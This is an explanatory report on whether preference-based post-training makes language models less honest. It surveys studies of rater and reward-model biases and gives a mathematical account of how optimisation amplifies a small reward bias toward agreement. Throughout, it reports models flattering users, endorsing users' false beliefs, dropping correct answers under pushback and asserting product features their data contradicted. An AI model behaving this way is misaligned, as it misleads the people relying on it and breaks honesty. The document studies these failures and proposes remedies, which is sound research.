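# Preference-based post-training and the honesty of language models

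## How models are trained on preferences, and what it would mean to erode honesty

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all began as predictors, and their developers then trained them further to answer questions and follow instructions instead of just continuing the text they received. Much of this further training uses preferences. People or other AI models compare answers to the same question, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Developers use preferences because most people can say which of two answers they like better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

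People can also like an answer that is false. Critics of preference-based post-training, the general name for these methods, argue that it makes models less honest than they would otherwise be. Judging that claim requires knowing where preferences enter the training, because much else happens to a model before and after that point.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of documents, while an algorithm adjusts its parameters to improve the predictions. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with questions about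 the capitals of Germany and Italy.

Many developers now add a midtraining stage at this point. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training, in which developers mix specialised material such as code, mathematics or worked instructions with the general text.

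Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but only in the assistant's replies. People used to write most of these replies, but other models now write a large share of them. For example, models including GPT-4o generated most of the roughly one million examples in Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024. After this stage, the model will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. However, each example gives the model only one reply to imitate, with no information about which other replies would have been worse.

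Comparisons supply that information. For a given prompt the developer samples two or more answers and a judge picks the better one. Since no judge can sit beside the model through millions of training steps, the developer trains a stand-in, the reward model. It is usually a language model too, altered so that it outputs a single number for an answer instead of more text. The standard way to fit those numbers to the judges' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B a logistic function of the difference in reward:

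P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for A. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy affects the score only to the extent that it affected what the judges chose.

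Then comes reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation and a model can find odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The objective is to maximise

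average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained model has drifted from the starting model. It is the average, over the answers the trained model gives, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. *Back to Basics* (2024), a study of the algorithms for this stage, calls the penalty crucial because the model's text loses coherence without it. The number β sets the penalty's strength. In Lambert's notation, a larger β holds the model closer to where it began. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the same objective with 1/β in front of the penalty, so in their formulas a larger β means more optimisation pressure. In both notations, the penalty preserves the starting model's faults as well as its strengths.

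This sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it has several relatives:

- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.
- Best-of-N selection leaves the parameters alone, draws N answers from the model and returns the one with the highest reward.
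- AI judges replace the human ones and leave the rest of the procedure much as it was.
- Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the reward from a program that checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code, so nobody's taste comes into it.

The relative importance of these methods has changed over time. InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, relied mainly on preference training. It was fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples, followed by comparisons on 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,000. Tülu 3 used around a million preference pairs and then finished with a small RLVR stage. Lambert reports that some 2026 recipes train several specialist models and distil them into one. A habit in a released model could have come from any of these training stages.

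### Honesty, accuracy and belief

Honesty means saying what one's best information supports, with no more confidence than it supports. A model that gives a wrong date because it learned the wrong one is inaccurate but still honest. It is dishonest if it learned the right date but gives another because the user seems to want it.

Telling the two apart requires some access to what a model takes to be true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask the model a factual question three times in neutral terms, then ask two indirect yes-or-no questions. They treat a consistent answer as the model's belief and record no belief if the answers conflict. Then they give the model a task that a falsehood would help it complete, and count a lie when its statement contradicts the belief. Among 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation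 of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are out of date, but the result is a good reason not to read a rising score on a factual test as a gain in honesty. The test also catches only outright falsehoods. It ignores omissions, and a model that states a guess as a certainty passes.

What a model represents internally can differ from what it says, and training could damage either. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined both in *Machine Bullshit*, using a simulated shop where an assistant had product data that the customer could not see. They compared a Llama 3 model before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When the data showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the model claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before the training and 67.9% after. To estimate the model's belief, they asked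 about the same matter in a multiple-choice question and measured the probability it gave each option. They concluded that the model had lost its commitment to reporting the truth more than it had become confused about what was true.

That is probably the most alarming version of the charge, but it needs two qualifications. The reward was an unusually direct incentive to please, so the experiment shows what such a reward can do but is little evidence of how far any commercial assistant has gone. And a multiple-choice probability is also an output, elicited by a different question, so it is a proxy for belief and not a direct measurement of the model's internals. *Represented but misread* (2026) does examine the internals of base models and their post-trained versions and, like Liang and colleagues, locates the change in how models read out what they represent.

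### Three charges

The best-known criticism of preference training is that it makes models sycophantic, meaning that they agree with or praise users when the facts or the merits call for correction. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) recorded a typical case in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. GPT-4 correctly named hydrogen as the remaining element in sodium bicarbonate, but when the user asked the same question and added a hesitant guess of nitrogen, it said that nitrogen was correct. Claude 1.3, another assistant of that generation, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user questioned its answer.

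Researchers define sycophancy differently, which affects how much a test of it can show about honesty. Shapira and colleagues count only endorsement of a false belief that the user has signalled. Some tests also count emotional validation or indirect advice. Comforting someone does not necessarily involve saying anything false, so a rise on such a test is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a rise in how often a model abandons correct answers.

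Preference training is also accused of harming calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. Confidence can mean either the probability the model assigns to its answer or the confidence it states in words (verbalised confidence), and training might damage only one of these. Poor calibration can also hide sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a model switches to the user's answer only when the user's suggestion outweighs the model's initial preference for its own. A model that has become more confident in all its answers will therefore switch less often, even if it gives the user's opinion as much weight as before.

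The remaining criticism is that training makes answers more convincing without making them more correct. This can happen even when the user has expressed no opinion. A judge who cannot check a proof or a medical claim has to go by how convincing it sounds, so training rewards answers that sound convincing. Sharma and colleagues found that people, and reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

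### What "erodes" requires

Preference training erodes honesty if it makes a model less honest than it was before that stage. Testing this causal claim requires comparing the same model before and after preference training, on the same questions. Examples of flattery from a released assistant are not enough, because they don't show how honest the model was before preference training or whether that training caused the flattery. Comparing assistants from different companies is not enough either, because they differ in many other ways.

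Outsiders cannot compare most commercial models at different stages of training, because the companies publish only the finished product. A few developers also publish intermediate versions, called checkpoints, which let researchers measure changes that were previously a matter of opinion. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models released with every stage, checkpoint and datapoint. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. In its trials, the assistant gives a verdict and the user replies with an opinion, a bare challenge or a neutral filler line. Researchers use the filler replies to measure how often the assistant changes its verdict without pressure from the user.

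Even when checkpoints are available, a rise in sycophancy has more than one possible explanation. The simplest is that the base model was already sycophantic. Yao and colleagues found that base models shift towards an answer just because someone in the prompt endorses it, and that they shift further for a professor than for a stranger who is usually wrong. Base models are trained only to predict text, so human ratings are very unlikely to have caused this.

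Supervised fine-tuning could also make models more sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, scored each stage of Olmo 3 7B on a test of social sycophancy, which covers validating users and accepting their framing of a problem. The base model scored 52.9%, the fine-tuned model 83.9% and the preference-trained model 87.9%. Comparing only the first and last scores would attribute the full 35-point increase to preference training, although 31 points came from the fine-tuning stage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preference training may still have contributed indirectly to that earlier increase, because much of the fine-tuning data came from frontier models that had been through preference training themselves. Ratings given to one model may therefore influence another that is trained on its examples.

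Base models are also awkward to test because they are not assistants. Yao and colleagues had to exclude one from their conversational test because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Starting the comparison from the fine-tuned checkpoint avoids this problem and better isolates the effect of the preference stage.

The third rival explanation is the context at the time of use. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 people, then had several models give personal advice with and without that material. A memory profile, which is a short summary of what the system has gathered about the user, raised overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, without further training. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Context may only bring out a tendency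 that training created, so this finding does not rule out training as a cause, but comparisons of a model before and after training must hold the context fixed.

All these confusions arose together in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT conspicuously sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model handled memory, and brought in fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the combination may have made the model sycophantic. Because the changes were released together, the episode can't establish that the thumbs-up reward was the cause, though it is the obvious explanation.

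In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a fine-tuned checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B on pairs of answers from a large model and a small one. Before this training, the checkpoint dropped correct answers under user pushback about 12% of the time. The rate rose to 35% when the large model's answers were marked as preferred, and fell to 0.6% when the labels were reversed on the same texts. Both runs used the same starting model and test, so the labels caused the difference, and the preference stage can evidently increase or reduce sycophancy. The experiment doesn't show whether human preferences are responsible for sycophancy, because a fixed rule chose the preferred answers and no person rated them.

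The cause of dishonesty determines where developers should intervene. If the ratings erode honesty, the natural remedy is to change the reward, for example by penalising agreement with false claims or by having a program check answers where possible. If the problem starts earlier, as Yang and colleagues argue, the remedy is to change the pretraining and fine-tuning data, or to add a midtraining stage that prepares the model to be honest before any judge scores it. That honesty then has to last through a preference stage whose reward may still favour agreement.

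## What human and AI raters reward

Training on raters' choices would make models more honest if raters reliably picked the more honest of two answers. This section therefore starts with the choices themselves, before any model has learned from them.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the features of an answer predict human preferences. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was friendlier and which agreed more with the user. A logistic regression on those features correctly predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

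Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature moved an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points from 50%. Truthfulness also helped, and in some reruns of the analysis an authoritative tone mattered more than agreement. Raters apparently liked both truth and agreement, and it is hard to tell from ordinary conversations which they would choose if they had to give one up.

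"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether the reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned from a mixture of human and AI judgments, preferred agreement to correction. In each prompt, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, for example that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and asked for the assistant's opinion. The reward model scored three kinds of answer: a persuasive one that agreed with the user, a bare correction ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me") and a correction with an explanation. It preferred the sycophantic answer to the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

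The 95% figure is weak evidence because a sensible rater might mark down a one-line denial as useless even when it is true. The 45% figure is more worrying, although the researchers deliberately made the test hard. For each misconception, they generated 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are also debatable, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease.

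Five crowdworkers without internet access made the same comparison for each pair. They tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who held the false belief, so vanity probably doesn't explain the decline. They couldn't always tell a good argument for something true from a good argument for something false. Raters can therefore reward a sycophantic answer without liking sycophancy, and better-informed raters would fix that part of the problem.

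### Whether the agreement was warranted

Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. The regression on HH-RLHF could separate correct users from mistaken ones only indirectly, through GPT-4's judgment of which answer was more truthful. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made this distinction central to their measurement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta.

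Their grader is a language model. It first gives each claim the user makes one of seven validity labels, including valid, contested, unsupported and invalid, with separate labels for matters of faith or value and for personal experiences that nobody else can check. Then it rates the answer on a scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). It flags an answer for inappropriate agreement if the answer goes along with a claim it should have corrected. On 299 answers labelled by three of the authors, the grader matched the majority 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged an answer that the majority did not, so it probably overstates the absolute rate of inappropriate agreement.

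They applied the grader to three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers acted as the user and picked the more helpful answer. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users who compare answers, usually from two different models. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture differences in values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. The "gap" below is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

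| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
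| Gap in answers flagged for inappropriate agreement | +2.3% | +2.0% | +0.1% |

Ties are the most common result in every dataset. Among the remaining comparisons, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 59% corresponds to a reward lead of roughly 0.36 points, and 52% to about 0.1. The conversion is crude because agreeable answers also differ from the alternatives in other ways, but it gives some idea of how weak the signal is.

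Much of the raters' preference for agreement is harmless, because they favoured agreeing with users whose factual claims were valid. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was 4.1 points less likely to push back against a user who was right, and in HH-RLHF it was 2.5 points less likely. Counting only inappropriate agreement shrank the agreement gap to about two points in those datasets and to nearly nothing in Community Alignment.

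The datasets differ on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. One of the paper's examples of the moral category is a tenant who wants to ruin a negligent landlord's ratings from multiple accounts. On claims in this category that the grader labelled invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The results depend heavily on who is rating and what they are rating, which suggests that a simple liking for agreement does not explain them.

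Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that annotators generally prefer agreement and models learn flattery from them. They think the pressure toward flattery occurs only with particular combinations of claims, users and instructions. They cite an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, which also found only slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets.

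That conclusion seems right, but the measurements are noisy. The team regraded many of the pairs with two other models, and any two of the three graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable (or that neither was) in only 54% to 61% of cases. Random grading errors shrink the measured gaps, so the true gaps could be larger, though all three graders found gaps in the same direction. One result from Community Alignment is also less reassuring. When a user made an invalid factual claim, annotators in the United States more often preferred the agreeable answer, by 10.1 points, though this rests on only 375 comparisons.

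A small average gap can also do more harm than its size suggests. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, a little optimisation is enough to make a model more sycophantic if answers that agree with a mistaken user earn even slightly more reward on average than answers that correct the user. An average over a dataset full of users who are right is a poor measure of that difference. The averages also hide differences between low-stakes and high-stakes claims. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was 7.8% for low-stakes claims and 16.3% for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it was 12.5% and 2.9%.

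If raters prefer agreement mostly when the user is correct, a reward model that can check the user's claim might learn to reward warranted agreement, but one that can't may learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but their audit leaves it open because they did not train any model on the human labels.

### AI judges and user profiles

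Developers who replace human raters with an AI judge have to tell it what a good answer looks like, and their instructions can unintentionally favour agreement. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values from a catalogue of 3,602 that other researchers had derived from real conversations with an AI. They chose values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each value, from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. Its rubric for social harmony favours answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposite rubric, which told the judge to put accuracy and correction first.

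The team trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, separately on each rubric for 1,000 steps. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After training, the models trained on the 20 values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, and those trained on the opposite rubrics on 36.9%. The difference, 2.95 points before rounding, was in the same direction for every value. It had been 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so the models were gradually learning a preference already in the rubrics.

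Part of that difference comes from the opposite rubrics, which actively discouraged sycophancy. The 20 values added only about two points compared with a neutral judge. The researchers had also deliberately searched for troublesome values. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others, such as "realistic expectations" and "intellectual objectivity", lowered it. The experiment shows that a well-meaning rubric can teach sycophancy, but not how often this happens in commercial training. One advantage of a rubric is that developers can read and rewrite it, which they cannot do with a crowdworker's taste.

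The paper's largest effect, which doesn't involve ratings, came from giving models information about the user. The researchers wrote 3,298 test prompts in the voices of invented users, each containing a claim that an assistant might inappropriately agree with, and gave them to 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

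A profile of a different user had little effect, and a long run of unrelated science and coding questions slightly reduced agreement. The models therefore seem to have responded to a description that fitted the user rather than to extra text. Personal conversation raised agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points without any profile, even when the conversation was somebody else's. Invented users state their views more plainly than real ones, so the authors expect the effect to be smaller in practice. The results agree with what Jain and colleagues found using real people's chat histories. Earlier training may have made the models easy to sway, but a developer can reduce the effect without retraining by leaving out the profile when a question calls for factual correction.

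### Confidence as a substitute for accuracy

Raters may also favour an answer for sounding surer than the evidence allows, whether or not the user has an opinion to agree with.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate answers for overall quality and another group mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The crowdworkers also had trouble judging facts separately from an answer's other qualities. They marked an answer as less factual when it belonged to a different prompt, although the researchers had told them to judge facts in absolute terms.

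The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers tended to be shorter and claimed less.

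Rated assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. That correlation alone proves little, because good answers may deserve more confidence, and Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which causes which. The errors that raters missed are stronger evidence, because the researchers had their own estimate of the truth to compare with the ratings. However, their checks were not blind or independent, and the models were from 2023.

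If raters favour confident answers, they might be rewarding confidence or punishing doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for both by searching the answers in four preference datasets, one of them Anthropic's, for phrases that express certainty ("I'm 100% certain") or doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe"). Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters preferred plain answers, which don't comment on how sure the speaker is, to both emphatic and hedged ones. They chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones.

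These differences are small, and the comparison did not control for accuracy. Models may hedge more when their answers are worse, in which case raters were partly right to reject the hedged answers. Still, the bias seems to carry over into reward models. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

Readers tend to treat a plain statement as a certain one, even though it doesn't claim certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. So raters who prefer plain statements to justified hedges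 teach the model to sound sure, even if they don't like emphatic answers.

Another of their experiments suggests that this bias is in the more harmful direction. Participants played 50 rounds with an assistant and got feedback after each decision. During the first 20 rounds, the assistant gave some participants five confident wrong answers and gave others five correct answers that it hedged. Both groups then had 30 rounds in which its confidence matched its accuracy. The people who had seen needless hedging recovered fully and made the right decision 98% of the time. Those who had seen false confidence reached only 86%.

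### People who rate answers to their own prompts

One possible explanation for the 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena is that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves. Someone who has just described a quarrel with a friend has a stake in the answer, and may take a correction more personally than a stranger reading the same exchange would.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's voters, who are real users, may choose the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may have values more explicitly in mind. Across the datasets, raters favoured agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and Chatbot Arena has the largest share of such users. The crowdworkers in the misconception experiment, who mostly preferred corrections, were judging a belief that was not their own. Sharma and colleagues expected this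 to make their feedback more reliable.

HH-RLHF fits less well, because its crowdworkers also rated from the user's side but their gap on invalid moral claims was only 3.4%, much closer to Community Alignment's than to Chatbot Arena's. Perhaps the gap depends on how much the rater cares about the answer, and a paid worker playing a user doesn't care very much. But the datasets also differ in topics, the models that wrote the answers, the instructions to raters and the raters' countries, and any of these could explain the difference. A proper test would show the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote the prompt and to several strangers, and compare their choices on claims known to be false.

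People may reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own messages than when they judge conversations in which they have no stake, as paid annotators often do. A thumbs-up button, like the one behind the extra reward in OpenAI's April 2025 update, gathers cheap and plentiful ratings, almost all from people judging answers to their own messages. If they do reward agreement more, training on those ratings would push models harder towards agreement than training on the datasets that researchers have been able to audit.

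## How optimisation enlarges a small bias in the reward

In most of the audited datasets, raters favour agreement with mistaken users only slightly, if at all. Training can make even a slight bias much larger. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically how a given reward changes a model's behaviour as optimisation pressure rises. In their analysis, a slightly higher reward for a fault can make it the model's usual behaviour, provided that the starting model already shows the fault some of the time.

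### Reweighting the starting model

The analysis concerns prompts in which the user signals a false belief. An answer either endorses the belief or doesn't, and the model's sycophancy is the share of its answers that endorse it. The training objective, average reward minus a penalty for drift, has an exact solution. For any prompt, the ideal trained model gives answer y with probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

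Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward, and β is the optimisation pressure. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In this idealised picture, optimisation multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, so an answer with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero. If one answer scores a point higher than another, β = 1 multiplies its probability relative to the other by 2.7, and β = 4 multiplies it by 55.

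The same reweighting determines what happens to any behaviour. Let g be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. Then

change in the rate of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers that show the behaviour have a higher average weight than answers that don't. For sycophancy, let p be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse the false belief, m₁ the average weight of those answers and m₀ the average weight of the others. The formula then becomes

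new rate = p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

and sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so comparing the average weights amounts to comparing the average rewards. The reward gap is the average reward of answers that endorse the false belief minus the average reward of answers that correct it. When this gap is positive, a little optimisation therefore makes the ideal model more sycophantic.

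Under stronger optimisation, the type of answer with the higher average reward can become less common, because exponential weights favour the few answers with the highest scores. Suppose every endorsement scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% are superb and score 5. Endorsements then average 1 and corrections 0.05. If the model starts by endorsing the belief 30% of the time, β = 0.5 raises the rate to 39%, but β = 2 cuts it to about 1%, because almost all the model's answers are now superb corrections. Shapira and colleagues give a general version of this example. Similarly, a few unusually persuasive endorsements could make a model sycophantic even if corrections score better on average.

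### A worked example

If every endorsement earns the same bonus, b, and the rewards of endorsements and corrections otherwise have the same distribution, the ratio m₁/m₀ is e^(βb).

A model that endorses a false belief 30% of the time has odds of endorsing it of 30 to 70, or 0.43. If β × b = 1, training multiplies the odds by 2.72 to 1.16, and the model then endorses the belief 54% of the time. If β × b = 4, training multiplies the odds by 55, and the rate rises to 96%.

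On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes an addition:

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + βb

The log-odds move by exactly βb wherever the model starts, but the resulting change in percentage points depends heavily on the starting rate:

| Endorsement rate before training | After, if β × b = 1 | After, if β × b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 96% |
| 5% | 13% | 74% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 36% |
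| 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% |

If a model's rate of dishonest answers is near 0% before the preference stage, optimisation has little to amplify, which is one argument for instilling honesty earlier. The rate has to be very near 0%, though, because strong optimisation pressure raises even a 1% rate to 36%.

Only the product of β and b matters, so a small bonus b can have a large effect if the optimisation pressure β is high. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a drift penalty of 0.02, which is a β of 50 in Shapira's notation. At that setting, a lead of 0.1 points for agreeable answers on false-belief prompts would in theory raise a model's rate of agreement from 30% to 98%. Agreeable answers had roughly that lead in Community Alignment, the dataset with the weakest preference for agreement, though that figure covers all claims, not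 just false ones. The 98% is an upper extreme because real training only approximates the ideal solution and reward models use different scales.

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. The change in a behaviour's rate is

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Because U depends only on rank, the size of the bonus matters only if it changes which answer comes first. If the bonus is the only difference between answers, the procedure returns an endorsement whenever at least one of the N drafts contains one. For the model that starts at 30%, that happens 76% of the time with four drafts and 94% with eight, however small the bonus is. When the drafts also differ in quality, a small bonus decides fewer of the contests and the drift is slower.

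### Which comparisons create a reward gap

Optimisation enlarges a reward gap but doesn't create it, so Shapira and colleagues trace the gap back to the raters. The relevant comparisons are mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each mixed pair, they convert the probability P that a rater prefers the endorsement to log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), and then average the log-odds across pairs. This average equals the reward gap if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly.

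A majority preference for agreement therefore isn't enough to produce a positive gap. Suppose nine in ten endorsements are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1%. Endorsements win 54% of comparisons overall. But each plausible one contributes log-odds of +0.41 and each absurd one −4.6, so the average is −0.09 and the reward slightly favours correction.

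A majority isn't always necessary either. If the numbers are reversed, so that nine in ten endorsements win 40% of the time and the tenth is so appealing that it wins 99%, endorsements lose most comparisons, 54% to 46%, yet the reward gap is +0.09. The audits of preference data counted how often the more agreeable answer won. That count is a reasonable guide to the reward gap, but it can give the wrong sign when a few answers win or lose by a lot.

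Real raters may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the average log-odds are +0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They also prove that the gap must be positive if the average log-odds are large enough compared with the reward model's errors, so the condition is more reliable for strong biases than for weak ones.

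This kind of bias favours whatever the user believes. It can therefore be positive for users on both sides of a dispute, and collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side wouldn't cancel it. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that some of it comes from raters who share the user's misconception and so favour answers that match their own beliefs. If this is right, it is another reason to expect more bias from people who rate answers to their own prompts.

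### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive gaps are, using factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The answers supporting the user's view had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

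These reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts and endorsement on a large minority. The exact share is uncertain because the two instructions probably changed the style of the answers as well as their content. An answer written to support the user may sound warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also fit the theory badly, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue, which is not really a false belief.

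Newer reward models have a similar weakness. *One Bias After Another* tested five, using only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored it above the correct one between 24% and 63% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction of drift. They divided the prompts by the sign of their gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the positive-gap prompts and fell on the negative-gap prompts, as the theory predicts. The test was fairly undemanding, since the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. It does show that a gap measured on answers one model wrote on instruction carries over to another model's ordinary answers. A version of the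 Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version, but a single pair of models is weak evidence about training in general.

The theory idealises both stages of training by assuming unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and an optimiser that reaches the exact solution. Perhaps more importantly, it assumes that what a model learns from one prompt has no effect on its responses to others. Real models generalise, so a habit of agreeing with users who are right could spread to prompts where the reward favours correction. The formulas leave out this effect, so they could understate the problem as well as exaggerate it.

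### A penalty on agreement

If a bonus for agreement causes the drift, the obvious correction is to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues ask which model stays closest to the ordinary trained model while endorsing false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that ordinary training produces it if the developer changes the reward on false-belief prompts to

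r(y) − λA(y), where λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

A(y) is 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. In the worked example, λ works out to exactly b, so the penalty cancels the bonus and the model still endorses the belief 30% of the time. The correction prevents preference training from making the model more sycophantic, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy the model already had. A developer who wanted less sycophancy would need a larger λ and would have to accept a bigger departure from what the raters preferred.

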